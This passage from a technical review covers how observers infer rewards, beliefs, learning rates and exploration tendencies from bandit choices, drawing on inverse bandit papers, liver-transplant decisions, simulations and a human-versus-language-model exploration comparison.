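If the arms form a sphere, the loss from moving a small angle away from the best arm grows with the square of the angle, so ω is 2 and the error shrinks as T^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many choices. As ω grows, the rate approaches 1/√T, at which halving the error takes four times as many.

Guha and colleagues also use the two-point method to prove a lower bound of order √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors. It applies to any inference method, as long as the learner explores every direction enough and has regret of at least the usual order, √(dT). The upper bound has the same dependence on T as the lower bound only in the limit of large ω, and even then it grows as d rather than √d.

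Besides the choices, the observer in these results knows the best arm and its reward, although Guha and colleagues say they can relax this assumption by estimating rewards relative to the best. The observer also receives a list of the arms that remain in each phase. The choices alone might not provide this list, because a learner can keep an arm under consideration without trying it if payoffs from other arms already reveal its value.

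To test the method on more realistic preferences, Guha and colleagues used MovieLens ratings from 6,000 users and 4,000 films to calculate d features for each film and d weights for each user. For ten random users, they simulated six phases in which the algorithm chose films and received ratings generated from the user's weights. They repeated this with Amazon ratings of digital music. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the length of the true weight vector. An observer who guessed zero for every weight would score 1.

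| Number of features | Films: observer | Films: learner | Music: observer | Music: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

With two features, the learner, who sees the ratings, is far more accurate than the observer. With eight, they do about equally well, mainly because the learner gets much worse. The observer can sometimes do better than the learner, possibly because they know the best reward. The results show that the method works on realistic sets of options, but the choices came from phased elimination, not people.

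In simulations with 4,000 artificial arms, the error fell roughly as T^(−0.41) to T^(−0.49). This was true even for arms on a sphere, where the theorem guarantees only T^(−0.25).

### When the options change

In a contextual bandit, the features of the available options differ from one choice to the next. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) uses liver transplants as an example. Each time an organ becomes available, doctors choose a recipient from the current waiting list. The observer sees the features of every possible match and the doctors' choice, but not how the doctors judged the outcome. The observer wants to infer each feature's true importance and how the doctors' beliefs about it changed over the years as medical knowledge changed.

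The first method assumes that the doctors learn by Bayesian updating. Their beliefs about the weights follow a normal distribution. Before each decision, they draw one set of weights from this distribution and then choose by softmax. They then update their beliefs using the outcome, which is a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

The observer starts with a guess about the true weights and the doctors' initial beliefs. Given this guess, a sampling algorithm generates sequences of hidden outcomes that could plausibly have led to the recorded choices. Each sequence determines the doctors' beliefs at every step. The observer then adjusts the guess to make these sequences more probable, and repeats the process.

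The second method assumes no particular way of learning. It treats the beliefs as a random walk, so that large jumps from one decision to the next are improbable, and samples the paths that fit the choices. It can therefore describe doctors who forget what they have learned or who respond to a new guideline. However, it recovers only the path of beliefs, because linking those beliefs to the true weights requires a model of learning.

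Hüyük and colleagues applied the second method to records of US patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020, using eight features such as age and blood-type mismatch. They suggest that policymakers could use such estimates to check whether a guideline had its intended effect. If a guideline promotes two criteria and only one gains weight in doctors' decisions, policymakers know which part to revise.

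Since nobody can observe the doctors' real beliefs, the study also simulated decision-makers on the same patient data. One knew the true weights from the start, and six others learned in different ways, including one who learned the weights gradually and then partly forgot them.

Guha and colleagues say these methods are empirically successful but lack a guarantee of consistency, so the estimates might not approach the truth as the record grows. The first method also takes the softmax temperature and the variance of the outcomes as given, so the scale of the inferred weights depends partly on these assumptions, as in the earlier examples of softmax choice.

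### Copying the learner's later choices

An observer who only wants to make good decisions doesn't need the rewards. *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) proposes suffix imitation, which discards the early part of the record, when the learner was still exploring, and imitates the rest. The observer looks for weights such that the option with the highest weighted sum differs from the learner's later choice as rarely as possible.

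The method discards the choices that the switching-round estimators use to infer the gaps. In an ordinary bandit, it would find only the best arm. In a contextual bandit, the best option changes with the features, and the learner's later choices show where it changes. These choices can reveal how much one feature matters compared with another, much as the emergency doctor's decisions about different patients revealed how the doctor weighed two kinds of error. They don't reveal the overall scale of the weights, because doubling every weight wouldn't change any of the choices.

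Kong and colleagues assume that after the discarded period the learner errs with probability at most η in every context, where η is below 1/2. Consider a context in which the observer's rule picks a wrong option. The learner picks the best option there with probability at least 1 − η, and the observer's option with probability at most η. The observer's rule therefore disagrees with the learner more often than the optimal rule would, by at least 1 − 2η. Averaging over contexts gives

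share of wrong choices ≤ extra disagreement / (1 − 2η).

If η is 0.1 and the observer's rule disagrees with the learner 4 percentage points more often than the optimal rule does, the observer's rule is wrong in at most 5% of contexts.

The observer can estimate disagreement from the L choices that remain after the discarded period. With d features and at most K options, the expected loss per decision is, with high probability, at most of order

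(1/(1 − 2η)) · √(d log K/L),

apart from logarithmic factors. Discarding more choices leaves a more reliable learner but a smaller sample. Kong and colleagues prove that any discarded period of length T^c, with c between 0 and 1, gives a loss of order √(d log K/T) when T is large. As a function of T, this is the same rate at which a standard learner's average regret falls, although the learner sees the rewards.

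The proof needs a strong assumption about the learner. Kong and colleagues argue that any low-regret learner satisfies it if the best option is always ahead by some minimum gap. Low regret limits the total number of mistakes, but a learner could still make most of them late, or make them repeatedly in a few rare contexts. The minimum gap is also restrictive. It doesn't exist in their own simulations, where each of up to 200 options has random features and near-ties are possible.

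The method nevertheless worked in those simulations. With 50 features, 200 options and 10,000 choices, the observer estimated the direction of the weights less accurately than the learner when it discarded no choices. Discarding too many early choices also increased the error. The best cut-off made the observer about as accurate as the learner, but finding it required knowing the true weights. A fixed rule that discarded the first 3,981 choices came close to this accuracy as the number of choices grew.

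Kong and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a rule that makes nearly optimal decisions in the kinds of contexts the learner faced. This is weaker than their conclusion that the learner's utility function is "entirely recoverable" from the record. Earlier in the paper, they note that many different weights can explain the same choices equally well.

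## Recovering beliefs from a person who randomises

The UCB estimator of Guo and colleagues relies on the near-tie that occurs when the learner last switches away from an arm. A person who partly chooses at random may pick B even when A looks clearly better, so little can be inferred from the timing of a single switch. Petriconi and colleagues instead use the probability of each choice to infer what the learner currently believes the gaps to be.

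### When beliefs and true gaps differ

An observer who wants to explain the person's behaviour should estimate the believed gaps. Hüyük and colleagues, who studied the changing priorities of transplant doctors, distinguish what decision-makers appear to optimise from what they ought to optimise. Even mistaken beliefs can be useful. Petriconi and colleagues suggest that a second learner could start from them and find a better strategy for the same task.

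Beliefs become more accurate as the person keeps trying each arm, but someone who gives up on an arm after a few bad payoffs goes on underestimating it. Suppose B pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the person tries B a second time only if the first try pays. With probability 0.6, the first try pays nothing and B's average payoff stays at 0. Otherwise, the average over the two tries is 0.7 in expectation. The expected average is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is below B's true mean of 0.4.

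*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions, this effect makes every arm's average too low in expectation. But *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can be positive if someone stops collecting data, or picks an arm to examine, because the results look good. An observer who measures every gap from the person's favourite arm chooses that arm for much the same reason, so a believed gap may be too large or too small.

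### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the learner's belief about each arm is a probability distribution, here a normal one with mean m and standard deviation σ. Before each choice, the learner draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is best under the learner's beliefs. *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) points out that the learner never calculates these probabilities.

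With two arms and independent beliefs, the difference between the draws has mean m_A − m_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². This gives

P(A) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* uses this formula to model choices. An observer who knows P(A) and both uncertainties can solve it for the believed gap. If the person picks A 80% of the time and the uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2, the believed gap is Φ⁻¹(0.8) × √0.05, or 0.19.

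There is no such simple formula for three or more arms, and the arm with the highest expected mean may not be the most likely choice. Suppose the learner is almost certain that A's mean is 0.1, while its beliefs about B's and C's means are each centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner chooses A only if the draws for B and C both fall below 0.1, which happens 29% of the time. It chooses B and C about 35% of the time each.

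### An approximation that the observer can invert

Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*, approximate these probabilities by treating the beliefs as independent and replacing the highest competing draw with a fixed number h. An arm's approximate probability is the chance that its own draw exceeds h:

qᵢ = Φ((mᵢ − h)/σᵢ).

The same h applies to every arm, and a simple search finds the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

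In the deliberately lopsided example with A, B and C, the approximation gives A a probability of 8% instead of 29%. Across five sets of tests by Menet and colleagues, the approximation's average total variation distance from the exact or simulated probabilities ranged from 5% to 14%.

Petriconi and colleagues turn the approximation into a decision rule, in which the learner calculates the probabilities qᵢ and chooses an arm accordingly. They also allow other increasing functions in place of Φ. Their main alternative comes from O'Donoghue and Lattimore's work and is

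Ψ(x) = exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)²/8).

A learner who uses Ψ has regret of at most order √(KT) for K arms and T choices, apart from logarithmic factors. Nobody has proved such a guarantee for a learner who uses Φ. But Ψ approximates Thompson sampling less closely than Φ does, and its average distance from Thompson sampling ranged from 6% to 37% in the same tests.

### From choice probabilities to believed gaps

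To recover the beliefs, the observer first applies the inverse function to each choice probability. With the normal function Φ, this gives

zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(qᵢ) = (mᵢ − h)/σᵢ, so mᵢ = h + zᵢσᵢ.

The observer doesn't know h, but it cancels when they subtract one believed mean from another. If A is the arm that the person chose most often in the whole record, the believed gap of arm i is

m_A − mᵢ = z_Aσ_A − zᵢσᵢ.

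The observer can calculate the uncertainties from the choices alone. If the beliefs about different arms are independent and the payoffs are normal with a known variance s, then after nᵢ tries

σᵢ² = 1 / (1/prior variance + nᵢ/s).

The payoffs don't appear in this formula, because a high payoff and a low one narrow the belief by the same amount. The table shows the calculation when the prior variance and the noise variance s are both 1.

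| Arm | Tries so far | Uncertainty σ | Choice probability q | z | z × σ | Believed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.84 | −0.17 | 0.22 |
| C | 15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −1.28 | −0.32 | 0.37 |

The method also works when the person expects some arms to be similar. The prior is then a covariance matrix Σ₀, and the updated matrix is

Σ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + N/s)⁻¹,

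where N is a diagonal matrix of the numbers of tries. If a thriller and its sequel each have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, watching the thriller once reduces the variance for the sequel to 0.875. The observer has to know Σ₀ and s, but not the person's prior guesses about the means, which are already part of the beliefs.

The size of the inferred gaps also depends on the assumed variances. If the observer's values for Σ₀ and s are both four times too large, every uncertainty doubles and so does every inferred gap. An error in the prior alone matters less as the person gains experience. Petriconi and colleagues multiplied one arm's assumed prior variance by factors from 0.25 to 4 and found the largest errors early in learning. An error in s doesn't fade, because after many tries the uncertainty is close to √(s/n). If the observer's s is twice the true value, the inferred gaps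 will be about 41% too large, however long the record.

When payoffs are 0 or 1, the choices alone no longer determine the person's uncertainty. If someone starts with a uniform prior and tries an arm ten times, the standard deviation of their belief about its success rate is 0.14 if five tries succeeded and 0.08 if all ten did.

### Where the inversion breaks down

Near a choice probability of 0.4, an error of 0.01 changes z by about 0.026. Near 0.01, the slope of the inverse is 37.5, which gives a linear estimate of about 0.37 for the same error. Such estimates are accurate only for very small errors. Mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 changes z by 0.27, and mistaking it for 0 makes z infinite. Ψ is about as sensitive as Φ near 0.01 but almost ten times as sensitive near 0.99.

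Strong preferences are hard to measure here too, so Petriconi and colleagues use only some of the choices, which they call relevant rounds. In a relevant round, the person picked an arm other than the most-chosen one, and both of these arms had a probability of at least γ, a threshold below 1/2. If γ is 0.15, choices of B in the table count but choices of C don't.

A higher threshold makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. When γ is 0.4, two arms must together have at least 80% of the probability, which rarely happens when there are many arms. Usable rounds also become rarer as the person learns and settles on a favourite.

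### Estimating probabilities from batches

The observer cannot determine the probability behind a choice from that choice alone. Averaging over many choices doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the person's probabilities may change after every payoff. Petriconi and colleagues consider a batched design, in which the person makes n choices with the same probabilities before updating their beliefs. The observer estimates each arm's probability as its share of the batch.

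By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one such share is off by more than x is at most 2exp(−2nx²). With K arms and M batches there are KM shares, so the chance that any of them is off by more than x is at most KM times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives an error bound of

η = √(ln(2KM/δ) / (2n)).

For 4 arms, 20 batches of 1,000 choices and 95% confidence, the bound is

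√(ln(3,200)/2,000) = √(8.07/2,000) ≈ 0.064.

A single share has a standard error of at most 0.016. The bound is four times as large because it covers all 80 shares at once. With the same 20,000 choices, the bound would be 0.094 for batches of 500 and 0.043 for batches of 2,000, but with larger batches the person learns from the payoffs less often.

### The error theorem

Let c be the steepest slope of the inverse function for probabilities between γ − 2η and 1 − γ + 2η. If every estimated probability is within η of the truth and 2η is less than γ, the error in the believed gap of arm i in a usable round is at most

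(σ_A + σᵢ) · c · η.

With the batch bound of 0.064 and a threshold of 0.2, c · η is 0.46 for the normal function. For arms A and B in the table, whose uncertainties add up to 0.3, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.14, compared with an estimated gap of 0.22. Raising the threshold to 0.4 would reduce c · η to 0.19, but these choices of B would no longer count.

The main theorem adds up the errors over all usable rounds and divides by the total number of choices, T. For a learner who updates after every choice and whose prior variances are at most 1, the result is at most

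c · η · [((1 + √(2s)) · √G + 2√s)/√T + (t + 1)/T].

Here t is the number of times the person chose an arm other than their favourite. G is the most information, in natural-log units, that T payoffs could give about the mean rewards, and it grows roughly as log T. For a low-regret learner with a unique best arm, the bound therefore shrinks towards zero if the slope and η stay fixed.

The proof uses the reduction in uncertainty about an arm each time it is tried. The squared uncertainties of the chosen arms sum to at most order G. The favourite's uncertainty after n tries is at most √(s/n), so the sum over its tries is at most 2√(sT).

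The corresponding bound for batches is much weaker. With four arms, independent priors, s = 1 and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, the expression that replaces the square bracket is at least 1.08. The fact that neither uncertainty can exceed 1 would alone give 2.

The error measure also falls partly because usable rounds become a smaller share of all choices. It equals the average error in the usable rounds multiplied by that share. Suppose a person's first 1,000 choices include 100 usable ones with an average error of 0.1, and later choices include none. The measure falls from 0.01 after 1,000 choices to 0.001 after 10,000, although the observer has not recovered any gap more accurately. Petriconi and colleagues acknowledge this and report the average error in the usable rounds separately.

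### Learners who only roughly follow the rule

Real learners may not follow the approximate rule exactly. To allow for this, Petriconi and colleagues compare a learner with a reference learner who follows the rule and has seen the same choices and payoffs. Let ε be the largest difference between the two learners' choice probabilities, and ε̃ the largest difference between their believed gaps for the arms chosen. If the observer knows the actual probabilities, the main theorem still holds with ε in place of η, ε̃ added to the bound, and the condition changed to 2ε < γ.

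A Thompson sampler with the same prior updates its beliefs exactly as the reference learner does, so ε̃ is zero. With two arms, we can calculate ε for the normal function. The approximate rule picks A with probability

Φ((m_A − m_B)/(σ_A + σ_B)),

while Thompson sampling divides the gap by √(σ_A² + σ_B²). The two probabilities differ by at most 0.083. When the uncertainties are equal, however, inverting the wrong formula makes every believed gap √2 times too large. In the earlier example of an 80% preference, it gives 0.25 instead of 0.19. The absolute error shrinks as the person learns, because in usable rounds the believed gap is never much larger than the uncertainty. With only two arms, an observer who expects Thompson sampling can avoid the error by inverting its exact formula.

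### Simulations

Petriconi and colleagues tested the method only on simulated learners. Their main simulations had four arms with mean rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, normally distributed payoffs with a variance of 1, and 100 runs. When the observer knew the exact probabilities and the learner followed the assumed rule, the method recovered the believed gaps up to rounding errors.

In the batched test, learners using Ψ made 20,000 choices in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Larger batches gave better probability estimates. Higher thresholds made the inversion more stable but left fewer usable rounds.

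These settings are an easy test of belief recovery. After one batch of 1,000 rounds, the learner has tried each arm about 250 times, and its uncertainty about each is roughly 0.06. If its beliefs are close to the truth, it will choose the second-best arm only about 4% of the time in the next batch. At a threshold of 0.2, most usable rounds must therefore come from the first batch, when the learner still considers all four arms equally good and so every believed gap is zero.

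Other tests let the learner update after every choice. In one, the observer received up to 500 extra draws from the learner's current probabilities in each round, which would require a person to repeat a choice hundreds of times without learning from it. In another, the observer saw only the choices the learner actually made and estimated the probabilities from each option's share of the last 20, 50 or 100. The errors generally shrank as the learners settled, but usable rounds became rarer. Petriconi and colleagues give no guarantee for this version, because the probabilities can change within the window.

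Petriconi and colleagues also inverted Thompson sampling and two other randomised algorithms, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, as if the learners had followed the approximate rule. The observer knew the exact choice probabilities, the threshold was 0.4, and the analysis kept only runs that met the theorem's condition on ε. With two or four arms, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. With eight arms, very few rounds were usable, and in one case only three runs met the condition. The researchers warn that the small overall errors with eight arms don't mean the inversion was more accurate.

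Whether the method would work on people depends on how they randomise. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* models human choices between two arms using the difference in estimated value, the difference in uncertainty, and the Thompson sampling term, which is the difference in value divided by the total uncertainty. The effect of the difference in uncertainty would mislead an observer who assumes pure Thompson sampling. Someone who thinks both arms are equally good, but picks the less familiar one 60% of the time out of curiosity, would appear to believe that it is better.

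## Estimating learning rate and randomness when rewards are recorded

In a laboratory bandit experiment, a computer pays out the rewards, so the researcher has a record of every choice and payoff. The researcher already knows the arms' mean rewards and wants to estimate how quickly the person learns from payoffs and how randomly they choose. These parameters may matter clinically. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found less exploration of uncertain options in people with depression and more random exploration in people with schizophrenia.

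### The standard model and an exact confound

Let Q_A be the person's current estimate of arm A's value. After the person tries A and receives a reward r, the estimate moves part of the way towards r:

Q_A ← Q_A + λ(r − Q_A).

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, the estimate for an arm the person didn't try stays the same. The person then chooses by softmax, with inverse temperature β:

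P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))).

For any value of λ, the researcher can use the recorded rewards to calculate both estimates before every choice. Researchers usually look for the λ and β that make the observed choices most probable.

Now suppose that a reward of r is worth v·r to this person, where v is their sensitivity to reward, and that all estimates start at zero. Every estimate is then always v times what it would be with a sensitivity of 1. This is true at the start, because zero times v is zero. If it is true before a try, it is also true afterwards, since

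vQ + λ(vr − vQ) = v(Q + λ(r − Q)).

The log-odds of choosing A are therefore βv(Q_A − Q_B), where Q_A and Q_B are the estimates for a sensitivity of 1. Doubling v and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so only the product βv is identifiable. Static softmax choice has the same scale confound, and recording the rewards doesn't remove it.

Researchers deal with this by fixing one of the two. Many set v to 1 and estimate β. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* instead fixes the softmax temperature at 1 and calls the reward sensitivity β. Both choices give the same estimates. If the estimate is lower for patients than for healthy people, rewards may matter less to patients, or patients may choose more erratically.

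### Why early choices reveal only a product

Even with v fixed at 1, λ and β are hard to separate at first. After n tries of an arm with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the estimate is

Q = λ · [rₙ + (1 − λ)rₙ₋₁ + … + (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻¹r₁].

If λn is much smaller than 1, all the powers of (1 − λ) are close to 1, so

βQ ≈ λβ × (total reward from the arm).

The early choices then depend almost entirely on the product λβ. For example, a slow learner with λ = 0.02 and β = 10 has the same product, 0.2, as a fast learner with λ = 0.04 and β = 5. The table shows how likely each learner is to choose A next if A has given a reward of 1 on every try and the learner has not tried B.

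| Rewards from A so far | Slow learner (0.02, 10) | Fast learner (0.04, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 98.7% |

Over the first ten choices of such a run, the KL divergence between the two learners totals only about 0.003. It would take roughly 2,800 runs to reach 8.1, which corresponds to typical odds of 3,300 to 1.

The two parameters are identifiable in principle. After one reward of 1 from A, the log-odds of choosing A are λβ. If the next try of A gives no reward, the log-odds fall to λβ(1 − λ), and dividing this by λβ gives 1 − λ. But for these two learners, the log-odds after the second try are 0.196 and 0.192, so their probabilities of choosing A differ only slightly, at 54.9% and 54.8%.

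Starting both estimates at another common value doesn't help, because with a small λ the early log-odds still depend on the product λβ. Unequal starting values would help if the researcher knew them. Someone who initially believes that A pays 0.6 and B pays 0.4 makes their first choice with log-odds of 0.2β, before λ has had any effect.

### How later choices separate the two

Suppose A and B give rewards with true probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Once the learners have tried both arms often enough, their estimates for the two arms differ by about 0.2. The log-odds of choosing A are about 2 for the slow learner and 1 for the fast one, so they choose A about 88% and 73% of the time. Each choice now adds about 0.067 to the divergence, and 120 choices are enough to reach 8.1.

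These later choices mostly reveal β. To estimate λ, the researcher can look at how quickly the influence of a reward fades. The weight of a reward on the current log-odds, k tries of the same arm later, is λβ(1 − λ)ᵏ. Taking logarithms gives a straight line in k:

log(weight) = log(λβ) + k · log(1 − λ).

The slope depends only on λ, and the height at k = 0 gives the product. A reward loses half its influence after 34 further tries for the slow learner and after 17 for the fast one. The difference is easiest to see when the rewards change. If A suddenly stops giving rewards, the fast learner's estimate of A halves in half as many tries as the slow learner's.

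### Exploration bonuses and the rank condition

People may also choose an arm because they are uncertain about it, or because they chose it last time. Zhang and colleagues include both tendencies by giving each arm the score

Q + φS + ρ·(1 if the person chose this arm last time, otherwise 0),

where S is the standard deviation of the person's belief about the arm. The person chooses by softmax with inverse temperature β applied to these scores. Psychologists call a positive φ directed exploration, and call the random part of choice, which grows as β falls, random exploration.

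The learning rule in these models is a Kalman filter, which updates Q as before but replaces the fixed λ with S²/(S² + s), where s is the variance of the payoffs. A person who is very uncertain about an arm therefore learns quickly from it. Zhang and colleagues fix this rule's parameters, mostly at the true values for the task, rather than estimating them, so the researcher can calculate every Q and S from the record.

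In each round, the log-odds of choosing an arm over a reference arm are a weighted sum of the known differences between the two arms in Q, in S and in whether the person chose the arm last time. The weights are β, βφ and βρ. The matrix X contains these differences, with one column for each weight and one row for each combination of round and non-reference arm. The parameters are identifiable if X has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

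To see why, let θ and θ′ be two sets of weights that give the same choice probabilities. They also give the same log-odds, so Xθ = Xθ′ and X(θ − θ′) = 0. If X has full column rank, then θ = θ′. If β is nonzero, dividing by it then gives φ and ρ.

The same condition applies to the probit model for two arms,

P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU).

Here V is the difference in estimated value, RU is the difference between the two uncertainties, and TU is the total uncertainty, √(S_A² + S_B²). If TU were the same in every round, V/TU would be a fixed multiple of V, and nobody could estimate w₁ and w₃ separately. In the two-armed task that Zhang and colleagues use, TU falls from 14.1 before the first choice to 2.0 after five tries of each arm.

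Zhang and colleagues argue that the condition almost always holds in both of their tasks, one with stable rewards and one with drifting rewards. Drift still makes the parameter estimates more precise. In a long stable task, the person's reward estimates settle, their uncertainties shrink, and each new row of X is much like the last. When rewards drift, the best arm keeps changing and the person becomes uncertain again about arms they have neglected, so the columns of X keep varying separately.

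Full rank doesn't guarantee precise estimates, since two columns can be almost proportional. The condition also doesn't cover an unknown learning rate, because the log-odds are not linear in λ. But λ and β are hard to separate for a similar reason. In the earlier run of rewards from A, raising β by 1% always raises the slow learner's log-odds by 1%. Raising λ by 1% raises them by 0.96% after five rewards, 0.58% after 50 and 0.07% after 200.

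### People and language models in two bandit tasks

For the stable task, Zhang and colleagues used existing data from 45 people recruited online. Each played 20 games of ten rounds, with two new arms in every game. For the drifting task, they used data from 31 men, mainly university students, who made 300 choices among four arms. The researchers also gave text versions of both tasks to language models available in 2025, with 300 runs of the stable task and 15 of the drifting task.

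They estimated the parameters with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which fits each individual and the distribution across individuals together. The table shows some of the group averages, with β measured per point of reward. They ran the "thinking" models, which generate reasoning before they answer, at their highest setting.

| Decision-maker | β, two arms | φ, two arms | β, four arms | φ, four arms |
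|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.09 | −7.98 |
| o3-mini, thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.11 | −2.93 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.06 | −9.98 |

By these estimates, a typical person in the four-armed task values an arm about 4.4 points more when its standard deviation is 5 points higher, which roughly doubles the odds of choosing it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking brings the language models close to human behaviour in the two-armed task, but that they fail to explore uncertain arms effectively in the four-armed task.

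The last row of the table is a reason to read negative values of φ cautiously. UCB has the lowest estimated φ in the table for the four-armed task, despite its uncertainty bonus. UCB treats rewards as stable, so its bonus for a neglected arm grows slowly. The fitted model assumes that the decision-maker knows about the drift, so its S for a neglected arm rises much faster. A decision-maker may therefore have a negative φ because it doesn't expect the rewards to change, not because it avoids uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe the parameters fitted to algorithms and language models as summaries of behaviour, and don't claim that these systems work as the equations do.

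The estimate for people also depends on the other terms in the model. Without the term for repeating the last choice, their φ in the four-armed task drops from 0.88 to 0.16, about one standard error from zero. People tend to repeat choices, and they are usually most certain about the arm they have just tried. Without the repetition term, some of this habit appears in the estimate as a dislike of uncertainty.

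### Parameter-recovery studies

In a parameter-recovery study, researchers simulate people with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 people who each made 300 choices in the four-armed task, and set the true group averages to the estimates from human data. They recovered estimates of 0.171 for β (true value 0.168), 0.872 for φ (true value 0.879) and 5.41 for ρ (true value 5.45).

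These are averages over the group, so they don't show how accurately the method recovers one person's parameters. The reported 90% interval for the average φ, from 0.831 to 0.914, also seems too narrow. The simulated people's φ values had a standard deviation of 0.85, so the interval should be at least three times as wide even if the researchers had known each person's φ exactly.

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* estimates a learning rate for each simulated individual separately. Its model differs slightly from the standard one in that the values of unchosen arms decay towards zero. The log-odds are again sums of past rewards with weights λβ(1 − λ)ᵏ, where k now counts all choices. These products and powers of the parameters make the fitting problem non-convex, so a search that only moves uphill can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

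The paper compares three fitting methods. The first is a local search from five random starting points. The second is Bayesian sampling, which draws many parameter values in proportion to how well they fit the choices and the prior. The third is the paper's own method. It first fits the weights as any sequence that never increases with k, which makes the problem convex, and then looks for the λ and β whose weights come closest to that sequence.

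Each set-up was simulated for 1,000 episodes of 200 choices. In the two-armed version, the arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after each choice there was a 2% chance that the computer would shuffle them. In the ten-armed version, the probabilities stayed fixed. The table compares typical errors for two of the methods with the error from ignoring the choices and guessing the middle of the range that the true parameters came from. Where each arm has its own parameters, the error is the length of the vector of all ten errors.

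| Set-up | Parameter | Local search | Bayesian sampling | Guessing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, shared parameters | λ | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Ten arms, shared parameters | λ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ten arms, shared parameters | β | 0.96 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| Ten arms, separate parameters | ten λs | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Ten arms, separate parameters | ten βs | 5.94 | 4.21 | 4.56 |

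When all arms share one λ and one β, 200 choices give useful though imprecise estimates. When each of ten arms has its own pair, local search does worse than guessing, and Bayesian sampling does only slightly better than guessing for β. The paper's own method is much faster but also does worse than guessing here.

The fitted models still predicted the simulated people's choices well. With local search, the average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities was only 0.034 in this last set-up. According to the paper, this suggests that several sets of parameters could lead to the same observed behaviour. The paper adds that poor recovery of λ and β is not always a problem, because researchers are often more interested in the estimated values of the arms.

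Nobody knows the true parameters of real people, but researchers can test the same people twice and compare the estimates. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* estimates separate learning rates for gains and losses. In a task where the better option switches, the learning rate for losses was moderately consistent between sessions, and more consistent than in the bandit task. The learning rate for gains was very inconsistent, whatever the fitting procedure. Inconsistency can come from estimation error, but people may also learn differently on different days.

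Estimation error makes it harder to link parameters to other measures, such as traits. Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, show that a range of parameter values can fit the choices about equally well, and that this greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with people's true learning rates, and estimation error makes up 40% of the variance in the estimated rates. The trait's expected correlation with the estimated rates is then 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation, a study needs about 143 people, compared with 85 if there were no estimation error.

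### Reaction times and eye movements

Ballard and McClure reduce this error by fitting choices and reaction times together, since each reaction time gives further evidence about the estimates the person has learned.

Reaction times could distinguish the slow learner from the fast one after a single reward, just as they separate caution from strength of preference in static choice. In the diffusion model, an inverse temperature of β corresponds to a barrier of β/2. After one reward from A, the slow learner has a barrier of 5 and a value difference of 0.02, while the fast learner has a barrier of 2.5 and a value difference of 0.04. Both choose A 55% of the time, but the slow learner takes four times as long on average.

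As in the static case, the researcher must assume a scale. A researcher who doesn't know how strongly a given difference in value drives the decision can determine the barrier from early choices and reaction times, but only the product of λ and that strength, not λ separately. Reaction times can still help later, when almost every choice is the same.

Ballard and McClure found that reaction times improved the recovery of learning rates in both simulated and real data. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* reports a lower learning rate in patients with schizophrenia, estimated with a joint model of choices and reaction times. Earlier models of choices alone had missed this difference, including in the same dataset. The joint model also accurately predicted a later, held-out test phase, while the choice-only model overestimated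 the patients' performance.

In *Nonparametric learning rules from bandit experiments*, Hu, Kayaba and Shum recorded where people looked during a two-armed bandit task and used this as an additional measure of participants' beliefs about the arms. This let them estimate how beliefs changed after each outcome without assuming the standard learning rule and fitting a single λ. Participants raised their opinion of an arm after a success more readily than they lowered it after a failure. Someone following the estimated rules would earn less than a fully rational Bayesian learner, by about 25% of the participants' average earnings.

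The approach requires a stable relationship between gaze and belief. If in some rounds people look longer at the arm they think is better, and in others at the arm they are curious about, the researcher may mistake a change in attention for a change in belief.

### Information from priors

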